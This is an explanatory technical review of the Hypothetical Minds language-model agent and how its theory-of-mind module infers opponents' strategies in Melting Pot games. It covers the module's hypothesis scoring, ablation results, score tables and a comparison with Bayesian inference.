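A trained policy chooses a new move at every step, but Cross and colleagues' agent reconsiders its strategy only after a duel or, in the kitchen, after a delivery. At the default settings, each reconsideration takes eight calls to the language model while the agent has no confirmed theory of its opponent, and two once it has one. Further calls turn the strategy into instructions. With GPT-4, 1,000 steps of two-player Running with Scissors took about 45 minutes and cost about $10. The game advances only when the program submits the next moves, so opponents get no extra moves while the model is writing.

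Mosquera and colleagues changed the game's timing so that agents play in rounds. Each agent chooses one instruction, and the round lasts until all the agents have finished. A simulation normally ends after 100 rounds, or earlier if no apples are left. The basic version took about two and a half hours on average and cost $8.57.

In the standard game, every player moves at every step. In Mosquera and colleagues' version, the bots make only one move for every two that each language-model agent makes. These bots harvest without restraint, so slowing them down gives the apples more time to regrow. An agent's score under this rule is therefore not a score on a standard Melting Pot scenario, even though the bots come from one.

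### One observation, followed to the moves

Cross and colleagues give an example from the start of a Running with Scissors episode. The agent is at (21, 10), near the eastern edge of the map, facing north. It has decided to play rock and aims to collect five yellow boxes, but none are in view.

The model's reasoning is that it should look for boxes closer to the centre, where it is also more likely to meet the opponent. It outputs five move_to instructions, the first from (21, 10) to (20, 10) and the last ending at (16, 10). A single instruction with (16, 10) as its target would have had the same effect, because the planner finds the route. West is to the left of an agent that faces north, and players can step sideways, so the plan amounts to five steps to the left without a turn.

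With a five-by-five window, each step brings a new column of five squares into view, and the code adds their contents to the memory. If the last step reveals a yellow box two columns to the left and two rows ahead, the model can output a command to move to the box's coordinates. The planner turns this command into two steps left and two forward, and the agent picks up the box when it reaches that square.

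The example also shows that a list of instructions can't express conditions. The model writes that it will change its path if it finds yellow boxes on the way, but the planner receives only the five moves. The plan can't change until the model is called again.

### Where the conversion fails

The planner finds a good route to a target but doesn't check whether the target is a good choice. Cross and colleagues report that their agent often crossed the map to collect resources when others were nearby. They attribute this to the model's limited spatial reasoning. In Arena, the prompt lists the distance to each box next to its coordinates, which should make this mistake easier to avoid.

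Long walks reduce the number of duels an agent can play. An agent that needs 50 steps for each duel fits 24 duels into 1,200 steps, while one that needs 60 fits in 20. In Prisoner's Dilemma, where each duel with strong mutual cooperation earns 2.81 points, the slower agent would score about 11 points less even if it made no strategic mistakes.

The simpler language-model agents that Cross and colleagues built for comparison had trouble in the kitchen when they carried a tomato to a pot that was already full. The action fails and nothing changes, so the model receives almost the same text as before. It is likely to give the same answer, especially since Cross and colleagues run GPT-4 with very little randomness.

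They added a checking step to their own agent in this game. After each plan, the model compares the kitchen before and after, judges whether the plan worked and suggests what to do next. This also helps with other impossible actions, such as picking up a tomato while holding a dish. Mao and Perrault's menu is meant to prevent such errors by hiding tasks that the current state of the game rules out.

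The code must also be able to read the model's reply. Cross and colleagues ask the model for reasoning followed by a Python dictionary, a list of labelled values in a fixed notation. A missing quotation mark makes the dictionary unreadable. The next prompt includes the resulting error message so the model can correct its mistake, but this requires another call to the model.

One published reply, from a reduced version of the agent playing against a bot that always chooses rock, shows how this happens. The model put the phrase "counter opponent's last winning resource" between single quotation marks, and Python reads the apostrophe in "opponent's" as the closing quotation mark. The reply would not have been usable even with correct punctuation, because its entries recommend observing the opponent, staying flexible and collecting resources efficiently but never name a resource to collect.

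## How Hypothetical Minds infers other players' strategies

Cross and colleagues built the agent Hypothetical Minds at Stanford University and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Its action planner can find a route to any box on the map, and its theory-of-mind module decides whether the next duel calls for rock, paper or scissors. Theory of mind is the psychological term for working out what others believe, want or intend, and the module does a small part of this. It has a language model write guesses about how another player chooses, uses the guesses to predict that player's next choice, and keeps a score for each guess.

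### From one duel to the next

The module runs after every duel. Suppose the agent has just played paper, with an inventory of one rock, five paper and one scissors, and received −3.27. The module then goes through five steps:

1. The language model estimates what the opponent played from the agent's own inventory and reward. A heavy loss with paper points to scissors.
2. The code checks which stored hypotheses had predicted scissors, raises their values and lowers the values of the others.
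3. The language model reads the record of duels with this opponent and writes a new hypothesis, for example that the opponent always collects scissors. The prompt includes the best earlier hypotheses, so the model can refine or repeat one of them.
4. The language model predicts the opponent's next inventory, once for each of the k best earlier hypotheses and once for the new one.
5. In the same call as the prediction, the model chooses an inventory that would beat it. Here that would be mostly rock.

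The chosen inventory goes to the subgoal module, which calls the language model again to produce instructions such as move_to and fire_at for the action planner.

The first step is to infer the opponent's inventory from the agent's reward. Cross and colleagues give the language model three worked examples and a rule of thumb for this. A reward of −1 or less means that the opponent held the type that beats the agent's, and a reward of 1 or more means that the opponent held the type that the agent's beats. Anything in between suggests similar inventories. Ordinary arithmetic could be used instead, since the reward formula narrows down the opponent's inventory.

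This rule fails when both players have collected very little. Suppose the agent has two rock, the opponent has two scissors, and both have one of everything else. The agent wins and earns 10 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.63, but the rule treats this as a draw. With four or more of its chosen resource, as the prompt recommends, the agent would earn at least 1.25 against the same opponent and the rule would work. The module records only the opponent's most common resource, so a wrong count does no harm if the type is right. If the type is wrong, the code lowers the value of correct hypotheses.

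These steps also determine how many calls the agent makes to the language model. Until it accepts a hypothesis, each round takes one call for the estimate, one for the new hypothesis and k + 1 for the predictions. The total is 3 + k, or eight with the default k = 5. Once the agent accepts a hypothesis, it stops writing new ones and predicts only from that one, so each round needs only two calls.

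### How a hypothesis earns trust

Each hypothesis has a value V, which starts at 0. After a duel, the code updates it with

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is +1 if the hypothesis predicted the opponent's choice correctly and −1 if it didn't. The learning rate α is 0.3, so each update moves the hypothesis's value 30% of the way towards r. Cross and colleagues took this update from the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a model of how animals learn to expect a reward. A hypothesis counts as validated when its value reaches 0.7.

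| Prediction | Result | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0.30 |
| 2 | Correct | 0.51 |
| 3 | Correct | 0.66 |
| 4 | Correct | 0.76 (validated) |
| 5 | Wrong | 0.23 |
| 6 | Correct | 0.46 |
| 7 | Correct | 0.62 |
| 8 | Correct | 0.74 (validated again) |

A hypothesis therefore needs four correct predictions in a row to be validated. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025), which reports tests of the agent in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, gives three as the typical number, but three raise the hypothesis's value only to 0.66. The agent must fight one duel before it can write its first hypothesis, so it can't validate one before the fifth duel.

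A single wrong prediction always takes a hypothesis below the threshold. Even a hypothesis with the maximum value of 1 would fall to 1 + 0.3 × (−1 − 1) = 0.4 and need two more correct predictions to recover. This works well against opponents that change strategy once and keep to the new one, because the agent starts looking for a new explanation after one wrong prediction. It works less well against a partner that sometimes acts at random, such as the noisy tit-for-tat player in Prisoner's Dilemma, because an unpredicted random defection suspends even a correct hypothesis for at least two duels.

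When no hypothesis is validated, the agent acts on the newest one, even if an older one has a higher value. A non-default option in the code uses the highest-valued hypothesis instead. The prompt partly compensates for the default behavior by instructing the model to repeat an earlier hypothesis if it already explains the record very well.

Keeping several hypotheses is most useful when their predictions have agreed so far. For example, one opponent always plays what would have beaten the agent's previous choice. If the agent has played paper several times, this opponent has answered with scissors each time, so "always plays scissors" fits as well as "beats my last choice". Both hypotheses lead the agent to play rock next, which wins. For the following duel, the first hypothesis predicts scissors again and the second predicts paper. The opponent plays paper, so only the second hypothesis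 gains value.

Cross and colleagues plotted the agent's reward per duel before and after a hypothesis was validated in two-player Running with Scissors. The reward was near zero or negative while the agent gathered information, rose sharply just before validation and stayed high afterwards. The rise before validation is almost true by definition, because a hypothesis must predict several duels correctly to be validated and the agent usually wins when it acts on a correct prediction. The high rewards after validation are better evidence, because the scoring rule doesn't guarantee that a hypothesis will keep predicting well.

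### Eight players and two cooks

In the eight-player Arena version of Running with Scissors, the module keeps a separate set of hypotheses and values for each opponent. It also splits the last two steps into separate calls. The model first predicts the next inventory of the opponent it has just fought, so the code can score the hypotheses about that opponent. Because the next duel may be with someone else, the model then chooses which opponents to look for and what to collect in a second call. The prompt recommends naming several opponents, in case one is hard to find or is still off the map after a duel.

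Keeping separate values for each bot slows validation considerably. The agent needs at least five duels with the same bot, one to write the first hypothesis and four to test it. Fewer than 20 duels fit into 1,000 steps, so it can validate hypotheses about at most three of the seven bots. It must therefore act mostly on untested guesses or on patterns across the whole group, which the model is prompted to look for. If all the bots play rock, the agent learns as much from a few duels with different bots as from several with the same one.

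In Collaborative Cooking, the module runs after each soup delivery. Hand-written code first labels the partner's actions, for example "Teammate picked up a tomato" or "Teammate delivered cooked soup". The language model uses these labels to write a hypothesis about the partner's role and competence, then predicts in a short phrase what the partner will do next. Another call judges whether the prediction matched the recorded actions, and this true-or-false answer determines r. A separate call chooses the agent's own strategy, so the formula of 3 + k calls doesn't apply exactly.

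This scoring is looser than in the matrix games, where a prediction names one of two or three choices. The prompt's sample prediction is that the partner will put tomatoes into a pot, but Cross and colleagues list no action label for this, so the model has to decide whether picking up a tomato is close enough. A vague prediction could also score well against a partner that does many things between two deliveries.

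### Three simpler agents for comparison

Hypothetical Minds could outscore a reinforcement learner because of its language model's general knowledge or its action planner. To measure what the theory-of-mind module adds, Cross and colleagues built three language-model agents from published designs and gave them the same subgoal module and planner.

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is the simplest of the language-model agents compared. The model reasons in writing about the situation and the other players, then outputs instructions. In effect, this is Hypothetical Minds with only the subgoal module. Reflexion adds a review after each plan, like the checking step that Hypothetical Minds uses in the kitchen. This review can detect that a plan earned a negative reward, but it doesn't test explanations of the opponent's behaviour by checking what they predict.

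PlanReAct is the closest comparison to Hypothetical Minds because both form a high-level plan and then pass it to a subgoal module. In Hypothetical Minds, however, the plan comes from the theory-of-mind module.

The following averages give each scenario equal weight:

| Game | Hypothetical Minds | Reflexion | ReAct | PlanReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running with Scissors, two players | 44.9 | 16.7 | 8.2 | 12.8 |
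| Running with Scissors, eight players | 14.3 | 2.7 | −1.9 | −2.2 |
| Collaborative Cooking: Asymmetric | 518.0 | 364.5 | 287.8 | 383.7 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, two players | 40.8 | 37.7 | 39.2 | 37.8 |

In two-player Running with Scissors, Hypothetical Minds earned 32 points more than PlanReAct, or about ten net wins per episode at 3.27 points each. All four agents used the same planner and knew the rules, so the planner alone can't explain this gap. In Prisoner's Dilemma, the lead over ReAct was 1.6 points, less than its standard error of about 2. The module makes a large difference when the right choice depends entirely on the opponent's next move, but adds much less, on average, in a game where defecting is a good reply to several kinds of partner.

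Cross and colleagues write that PlanReAct and Hypothetical Minds differ only in the theory-of-mind module, but in the kitchen game Hypothetical Minds also has the checking step, which PlanReAct lacks. Some of the 134-point gap may therefore come from fewer wasted moves rather than a better understanding of the partner.

Each PPO agent in the baseline population started with its own random weights and shared none with the others, so it didn't train against copies of itself. Training lasted 100 million steps, compared with a billion for each of the learners from 2022.

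### Removing parts of the module

Cross and colleagues also tested reduced versions of the module in two-player Running with Scissors, with five episodes for each of the nine scenarios.

| Version | Prompting | Scores hypotheses | Refines hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Mind Prompting | All reasoning steps in one call | No | No |
| Modular Mind Prompting | Separate calls for each step | No | No |
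| Modular Mind Prompting with evaluation | Separate calls for each step | Yes | No |
| Evaluation and refinement only | No theory-of-mind instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Full module | Separate calls for each step | Yes | Yes |

Splitting the reasoning into separate calls consistently worked better than using a single call, and scoring the hypotheses improved the results further. Both the full module and the version without refinement averaged more than 10 in every scenario. Refinement helped most against the opponent that always counters the agent's previous choice. This makes sense because a model is unlikely to describe that rule correctly on its first attempt, whereas a rule like "always plays rock" needs no refinement. Apart from the threshold of 10, the results of this test appear only in a bar chart.

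The version without theory-of-mind instructions did very well against adaptive opponents but struggled against fixed ones. Cross and colleagues suggest that an agent needs explicit reasoning about the other player to recognise that the player's strategy never changes. But this version also used a different scoring method, which evaluated the agent's own strategies by reward instead of evaluating theories about the opponent. Strategies the agent had used were scored by the actual reward. For the others, the model judged whether they would have won or lost, and the code entered +3 or −3.

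The threshold in this version was 3. If the update rule was the same as in the full module, these imagined wins could bring a value close to 3 but never to it. Only actual rewards above 3 could raise the value past the threshold, and at 3.27 per win, that would take eight wins in a row. The agent would therefore have kept rewriting its strategy long after finding one that worked. This could also explain its trouble with opponents that never change, so the test doesn't show that the missing instructions caused it.

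Another test varied k, the number of earlier hypotheses that the agent continues to check. With k = 0, it acts on a new guess after every duel and keeps no scores. The largest increase in rewards came from keeping some earlier hypotheses instead of none, especially against opponents that are hard to predict. Raising k above three brought only small gains, and raising it above five may have reduced rewards. Keeping earlier hypotheses helps mainly because a good guess stays available after the next duel, and the agent only needs to keep a few for that.

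Cross and colleagues also tested the learning rate and the threshold, but only with Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, and in two scenarios. The agent did better than chance at every setting, and smaller learning rates worked best. The learning rate strongly affects how quickly the agent accepts or drops a hypothesis. With α = 0.5, two correct predictions validate a hypothesis. With α = 0.1 it takes twelve, but the value of a well-established hypothesis falls only from 1 to 0.8 after a wrong prediction, and the hypothesis stays in use. The result suggests that the exact settings are not critical, although an opponent that often changes its strategy would be a harder test than an average over two scenarios.

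### Changing the language model

The main results use a November 2023 preview of GPT-4. Cross and colleagues repeated the experiments with GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, running each model three times. GPT-4 did significantly better than both in every game tested. Llama 3 came second in two-player Running with Scissors and in Collaborative Cooking, but did worse than GPT-3.5 in Prisoner's Dilemma. It couldn't play the Arena version of Running with Scissors because the prompts were too long. These results also appear only as a chart.

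Changing the model affects every part of the agent. A weaker model may write poor hypotheses, misread rewards, pick distant boxes or produce replies that the code can't parse. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues removed most of these complications by having the agent play 300 rounds of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with no map to cross and no hidden inventories. They used GPT-4o for most of their experiments.

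The opponents were seven bots that followed a pattern in 90% of rounds and broke it in the rest. Four based their moves on their own or the player's previous move. Two chose according to whether they had won, lost or tied, and the last combined both kinds of information. A player who chooses at random wins a third of the rounds.

Hypothetical Minds won 74 to 77% of rounds against three of the four simplest bots. One of these three, like the adaptive opponent in Melting Pot, plays the move that would have beaten the player's previous one. ReAct won only 14 to 50% of rounds against the four simplest bots, so the module helps with inference itself, even without any walking or aiming.

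Against the fourth simple bot, which copies the player's last move, the agent did worse than chance. It often mistakenly concluded that the bot was playing whatever would have beaten the agent's previous move. With Llama 3 as the language model, the agent did well against this bot but was weaker against several others. A model that is more capable overall can therefore be worse at recognising a particular strategy.

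Cross, Brockbank and colleagues then gave the agent a written description of its opponent's true strategy. It won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven bots, including those that based each move on the last result, which it had barely beaten before. It did almost as well when it had to choose from a list of all seven strategies. The agent could usually test and exploit the right hypothesis in this game, so its main difficulty was coming up with it.

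Producing more guesses didn't solve this. Win rates hardly changed as the number of stored hypotheses rose from one to nine, and making the model's output more random lowered them against all five bots the agent had been beating. Adding a hint to the prompt worked better. With an instruction to check whether the opponent's moves depended on the previous result, the agent won 67% and 72% of rounds against the two bots that follow this kind of rule.

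The Melting Pot prompts also contain hints, and the agent's scores partly reflect how well those hints match the bots. An opponent that follows a less familiar rule could be much harder for the agent, even if it were just as predictable.

### How close the method is to Bayesian inference

Cross and colleagues describe the module as a natural-language approximation of Bayesian inference. In Bayesian inference, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence is proportional to

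prior probability × likelihood

According to the paper's formula, the agent selects the hypothesis with the largest product of prior and likelihood. The prior is how plausible the hypothesis was before the evidence, and the likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The language model's knowledge supplies the prior, and the hypothesis's value stands in for the likelihood.

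The resemblance holds at a general level. Hypotheses gain support when they predict what happens and lose it when they don't, and the model is more likely to propose strategies it finds plausible. But V isn't a probability, and it responds differently to evidence.

A Bayesian player could compare two hypotheses about an opponent: that it plays rock 90% of the time and paper and scissors 5% each, or that it chooses at random. Each time the opponent plays rock, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis are multiplied by 0.9 / (1/3) = 2.7. Starting from even odds, four rocks in a row bring them to about 53 to 1. If the opponent then plays paper, the odds are multiplied by 0.05 / (1/3) = 0.15 and fall to about 8 to 1, so the Bayesian player would still strongly favour the first hypothesis. In Hypothetical Minds, the value of that hypothesis drops from 0.76 to 0.23 after the opponent plays paper,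 and the agent starts looking for another hypothesis.

This happens partly because the update rule gives recent results more weight, which is reasonable in games where opponents change their strategy. A Bayesian model that allowed for such changes would also discount old evidence, but the rate would depend on how often opponents were expected to change, while α is the same for every opponent.

The agent also reduces every prediction to a single choice. A hypothesis that an opponent plays rock two thirds of the time and scissors otherwise leads to the prediction "rock" and counts as wrong whenever scissors appears, even though the hypothesis includes scissors. Its average result would be 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so its value would stay near 1/3 and pass 0.7 only after lucky runs. A hypothesis has to be right 85% of the time for its value to average 0.7. The module therefore suits opponents with clear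 rules much better than opponents that mix their choices.

The prior has no numerical value, because every new hypothesis starts at 0 however plausible it is. The agent never evaluates a strategy that the language model doesn't generate, no matter how much evidence there is for it. The researchers' hints also become part of the prior. For example, the sample hypothesis in the prompt is that the opponent always plays scissors, and the agent scores highest against pure scissors players in both versions of Running with Scissors. This could be a coincidence or an effect of the map, and a test with a different sample hypothesis would help determine the cause.

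Hypothetical Minds doesn't give a new hypothesis credit for fitting duels that have already taken place. The language model wrote the hypothesis with those results in its prompt, so a good fit would be weak evidence that the hypothesis is right. The downside is that even a hypothesis that correctly explains ten earlier duels still needs four new ones for validation.

The agent departs most clearly from Bayes' rule before validation, when it uses its newest hypothesis by default instead of the one with the highest value. It therefore isn't selecting the most probable explanation even by its own measure. Cross and colleagues also don't compare the values with probabilities calculated by Bayes' rule, which would be possible for the simpler opponents. The evidence supports only the more modest claim that testing guesses against predictions helps the agent win.

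Other work stays closer to the Bayesian model. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, by Kim, Sclar and colleagues, presents ThoughtTracing, a method that generates hypotheses about a person's mental state and weights them according to the person's observed actions. It was inspired by sequential Monte Carlo, a family of statistical methods that approximates changing probabilities with a set of weighted guesses. Such a method can consider several explanations at once, each weighted by its support, whereas Hypothetical Minds acts on one hypothesis at a time.

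### Later agents

A search for work published up to October 2026 found no agent that extends Hypothetical Minds on Melting Pot, and no study that reran the original there with a newer language model. The only available scores for this design therefore come from the 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models may well write better hypotheses and waste fewer steps, but it is unknown how much this would raise the scores.

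The most closely related agents play Overcooked, the cooking game on which Melting Pot's kitchen is modelled. The agent in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) chooses between three levels of reasoning that its partner might use, rather than writing free-form hypotheses. A level-0 partner acts without modelling anyone else, a level-1 partner expects a level-0 player, and a level-2 partner expects a level-1 player. The agent gives more weight to the levels that better predict its partner's actions.

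One of its two weighting methods, Hedge, multiplies each weight by a factor that shrinks as errors accumulate, which has the same form as a Bayesian update. When the partner was a simple planning program, Hedge gave levels 0, 1 and 2 average weights of 0.75, 0.08 and 0.18. With a partner trained by reinforcement learning, the weights were 0.55, 0.09 and 0.36. Level-0 and level-2 players sometimes make identical decisions, so the weight on level 2 doesn't mean the partner was reasoning about the agent. The agent can easily compare every explanation because the list is short, but it can't discover a strategy outside that list.

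*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) is also about cooperation in a kitchen, in a version of Overcooked with burritos. These games have their own maps, recipes and partners, so their scores can't be compared with Melting Pot's.

Researchers still use Melting Pot, but the recent examples involve trained policies. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains reinforcement learners to model other agents in six types of game, including Prisoner's Dilemma and Clean Up. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses Prisoner's Dilemma, Clean Up and Commons Harvest: Open to test whether a single trained policy can act out different personalities. It mainly measures how distinct and recognisable the personalities are, so it provides no new returns to compare with those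 of Hypothetical Minds.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), two newer language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, instead played similar games by writing complete policies as Python programs. Each model could revise its program up to three times, each time after seeing test results. The games were Gathering, in which players collect apples and can temporarily remove rivals, and a version of Cleanup. Ten players ran the same program for 1,000 steps.

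The best programs, written by Gemini, scored about 459 points per player in Gathering and 275 in Cleanup. A reinforcement learner with hand-made features scored 77 and −16, and a hand-written program that walked to the nearest apple scored 129 and 10. The reinforcement learner was much simpler than the deep networks behind Melting Pot's published baselines. The programs also had access to the entire map, while Hypothetical Minds gets only a small window.

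The largest difference is in the co-players. All players in Gallego's games ran the same code, so a program could divide the map into territories that the other players would also follow. It didn't need to infer what unfamiliar players were doing, which is the problem the theory-of-mind module was built to solve.

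## Running with Scissors: language-model agents ahead of the learned baselines

Language-model agents lead the learned baselines most clearly in Running with Scissors. In the two-player version, Hypothetical Minds has the highest average score in all nine scenarios, while OPRE and PPO stay near zero. In the eight-player version, Hypothetical Minds leads by less in six of the eight scenarios and loses points in the other two.

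### Nine two-player scenarios

Cross and colleagues ran five episodes per scenario for each language-model agent. The averages below are adjusted for episode length, and the figures after ± are standard errors. The "counter bot" always plays whatever would have beaten the agent's previous choice.

| Opponent | Hypothetical Minds | Reflexion | ReAct | PlanReAct | PPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
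| Fixed choice, drawn at random | 50.8 ± 8.6 | 21.0 ± 10.2 | −1.0 ± 3.9 | 5.5 ± 3.6 | −2.9 ± 1.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Counter bot | 23.2 ± 4.7 | −3.5 ± 3.5 | −2.3 ± 4.2 | 21.1 ± 5.0 | 0.5 ± 1.6 | −0.1 ± 0.0 |
| Fixed choice or counter bot | 54.6 ± 4.3 | 29.3 ± 12.5 | 17.1 ± 7.2 | 16.6 ± 6.1 | −1.1 ± 2.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| May switch after two duels | 40.6 ± 11.1 | 30.9 ± 5.4 | 12.8 ± 4.7 | 13.2 ± 6.4 | 0.8 ± 0.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
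| Switches after one duel, or counter bot | 48.5 ± 6.3 | 1.9 ± 4.2 | −1.5 ± 6.1 | 9.0 ± 5.1 | −2.4 ± 1.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Gullible bot | 12.9 ± 5.1 | 8.2 ± 3.2 | 2.5 ± 1.9 | 7.2 ± 3.4 | 0.1 ± 0.6 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| Always rock | 50.5 ± 4.4 | 17.9 ± 9.5 | 14.3 ± 8.6 | 15.6 ± 4.3 | 1.2 ± 2.0 | 0.2 ± 0.0 |
| Always paper | 59.6 ± 4.0 | 13.2 ± 6.8 | 2.7 ± 2.3 | 13.0 ± 4.4 | −0.1 ± 1.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| Always scissors | 63.8 ± 5.1 | 31.0 ± 6.5 | 29.0 ± 4.3 | 14.4 ± 3.3 | −4.2 ± 1.4 | −0.3 ± 0.0 |

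Against a bot that always makes the same choice, the agent only has to find the right counter and stay with it. Hypothetical Minds does this well. It scores 63.8 points against the bot that always plays scissors, or about 19.5 more wins than losses at 3.27 points per clear win. The agent earns little until it validates a hypothesis, so most of these wins must come afterwards. If its first five duels netted zero points, it would need about 20 straight wins to reach that score.

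The first scenario in the table also uses fixed bots but draws one of the three at random. This makes little difference to Hypothetical Minds, because it is never told which bot it will meet.

ReAct and Reflexion both do best against scissors and worst against paper. A player that favors rock would show this pattern, since rock beats scissors and loses to paper. Some of their points against scissors may therefore come from a preference for rock rather than from adapting to the opponent.

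### Opponents that switch

In the scenario where bots may switch after two duels, a third of them change their choice and keep the new one. A bot that began with rock changes to scissors, which beats the paper that an attentive opponent would be collecting by then. The other two thirds never change, but half of these collect only one resource before each duel. Beating such a bot with five of the right resource earns 1.43 points instead of 3.27.

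The score in this scenario therefore depends heavily on which bots happen to appear in the five episodes. This may explain why Hypothetical Minds has its largest two-player standard error here, at 11.1. Reflexion's average is only about 10 points lower than that of Hypothetical Minds.

In the next scenario, the type of bot is harder to infer from the record of duels. Three quarters of the bots switch their choice once, after the first duel, and the rest are counter bots. If the agent beats rock with paper in the first duel and keeps playing paper, both kinds of bot play scissors in every later duel, so the agent has to change its own choice to tell them apart.

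Hypothetical Minds scores 48.5 on Running with Scissors, and Reflexion scores 1.9. Hypothetical Minds keeps several hypotheses and tests each against the next duel, which should help in this game. But part of the gap could also come from which opponents each agent happened to face.

The same caution applies to the scenario that mixes fixed bots and counter bots. Each episode has a 75% chance of using a fixed bot, so the chance that all five do is about 24% (0.75⁵). Hypothetical Minds scores 54.6 in this scenario, slightly more than against the fixed bots alone, so it may have met few or no counter bots.

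### Beating an opponent who counters the last move

The counter bot picks its first choice at random and collects at least five resources before each duel. An agent can beat it in every later duel by going through the three choices in the right order:

| Duel | Agent plays | Counter bot plays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Random choice | Depends on the draw |
| 2 | Scissors | Paper, which beats rock | Win |
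| 3 | Paper | Rock, which beats scissors | Win |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors, which beats paper | Win |
| 5 | Scissors | Paper, which beats rock | Win |

The rule is to play whatever the agent's last choice would have beaten. If rock is 0, paper is 1 and scissors is 2, with 0 following 2, each choice beats the one before it. When the agent's last choice was x, the bot plays x + 1. The agent then loses if it repeats x, draws with x + 1 and wins with x + 2, the choice that x beats.

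Playing the counter to the bot's latest choice works against fixed bots but fails here, because this bot counters the agent's previous choice. Suppose the bot has just played paper against the agent's rock. The agent plays scissors next and wins, because the bot plays paper again to beat that rock. The agent then repeats scissors to counter paper, but the bot plays rock to beat scissors, and the agent loses. From then on the agent alternates between winning and losing, for an average of zero. With a different start, it draws every duel. Reflexion and ReAct, at −3.5 and −2.3, score about what this strategy would.

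PlanReAct scores 21.1 and Hypothetical Minds 23.2, a gap well within the standard errors. Cross and colleagues take the close scores as a sign that planning at two levels helps, since PlanReAct also forms a strategy before it writes instructions. But two-level planning doesn't explain why PlanReAct scores only 13 to 16 against the fixed bots, which are easier. Perhaps its plans often assume an opponent who reacts. Such plans win against the counter bot, but a player who keeps cycling through the choices against a fixed bot wins, loses and draws equally often.

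Even Hypothetical Minds earns less than half as much here as against any fixed bot. Its 23.2 points amount to about seven net wins.

### A bot that should be tricked

Agapiou and colleagues trained the gullible bot to watch what the other player collects and respond with the counter. To beat it, the agent must feint by picking up some rock where the bot can see it, waiting for the bot to collect paper, and then collecting scissors.

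A feint leaves unwanted resources in the inventory. If the agent picks up one rock as bait and then collects scissors until it holds five, its inventory of rock, paper and scissors is (2, 1, 5). Against a bot with (1, 5, 1), it earns (5 − 2)/8 × 40/7 = 2.14 points, which is about a third less than it would earn without the extra rock but still worthwhile.

Hypothetical Minds cannot plan this, because its theory-of-mind module chooses a whole inventory to collect without considering the order of pickups or who is watching. Cross and colleagues attribute its 12.9 points to the bot's weakness. In practice, the bot doesn't scout effectively and often repeats the same choice, so the agent can exploit it as it would a fixed bot. One reason may be the bot's five-by-five window, which lets it see only opponents that come very close.

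### Eight players

In Arena, the agent meets seven bots and can choose which of them to fight.

| Co-players | Hypothetical Minds | Reflexion | ReAct | PlanReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots of all three types | 13.3 ± 6.9 | 1.1 ± 3.6 | 3.5 ± 3.2 | −8.0 ± 4.1 |
| Gullible bots | −2.6 ± 3.4 | −1.8 ± 2.3 | −5.6 ± 4.0 | 0.9 ± 3.6 |
| Mostly rock, some switch to scissors | 16.2 ± 3.9 | −1.7 ± 2.3 | −4.4 ± 2.0 | 2.1 ± 3.2 |
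| Mostly paper, some switch to rock | 11.6 ± 4.5 | 1.6 ± 2.2 | −4.2 ± 3.6 | 0.9 ± 3.6 |
| Mostly scissors, some switch to paper | −2.6 ± 5.7 | 10.6 ± 2.2 | −1.2 ± 3.3 | −2.4 ± 3.1 |
| All rock | 21.8 ± 3.0 | 1.4 ± 2.0 | −4.3 ± 3.1 | −7.1 ± 2.0 |
| All paper | 24.9 ± 2.5 | −1.1 ± 1.4 | −10.7 ± 2.5 | −4.0 ± 3.1 |
| All scissors | 32.1 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 4.5 | 11.6 ± 2.0 | −0.2 ± 2.6 |

The learned agents again stay close to zero, with averages between −2.4 and 1.7.

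Hypothetical Minds does best when all seven bots make the same choice, because it can then use a duel with one bot to predict the others. It scores 32.1 points against scissors bots in Arena, about half the 63.8 it earns against a scissors bot in the two-player game, but players in Arena sit out much longer after each duel.

Cross and colleagues' results list the sixth scenario's population as all rock and the seventh's as all paper, as in the table above, but their appendix reverses the two. Hypothetical Minds' scores in these scenarios differ by only 3.1 points, so its lead doesn't depend on which version is correct, but a comparison between rock and paper opponents in Arena would.

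In the mixed populations, about a third of the bots switch after two duels to the choice that beats the obvious counter. In the population that mostly plays rock, for example, this minority switches to scissors. An agent with paper that fights whoever it meets then wins two thirds of its duels and loses a third, so it averages a third of a full win per duel, or about 1.09 points. An agent with rock draws with the majority and beats the minority, which gives the same average without any clear losses. To do much better, an agent has to remember which bot plays what and choose its opponents.

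Hypothetical Minds earns 16.2 points in this population, about two thirds of its score against bots that never switch. It would be expected to earn only one third of that score if it played paper against every bot indiscriminately. It may have learned to avoid some of the switchers, although it also benefits from early duels in which they still play rock.

The agent scores −2.6 against the scissors mixture, which Cross and colleagues attribute to one very bad episode in which the minority exploited it. But the standard error over the five episodes is 5.7, so the other four can't have averaged more than about 4 points. Even without the bad episode, the agent would have finished well behind Reflexion's 10.6. Reflexion's score may partly reflect an apparent tendency to play rock, since it scores nearly the same against bots that all play scissors.

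The gullible bots are also harder to beat in Arena, where no agent scores clearly above zero. Players there see an area of 11 by 11 squares, so these bots are much more likely to notice what an opponent collects. If Hypothetical Minds won in the two-player game because the bots scouted poorly, the wider view would remove that advantage.

### Why the learned agents score near zero

One explanation is that training in a population teaches agents to be hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses all three equally often earns zero on average against anyone. With equal weights, the expected payoffs are

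against rock: (0 + 10 − 10) / 3 = 0

against paper: (−10 + 0 + 10) / 3 = 0

against scissors: (10 − 10 + 0) / 3 = 0

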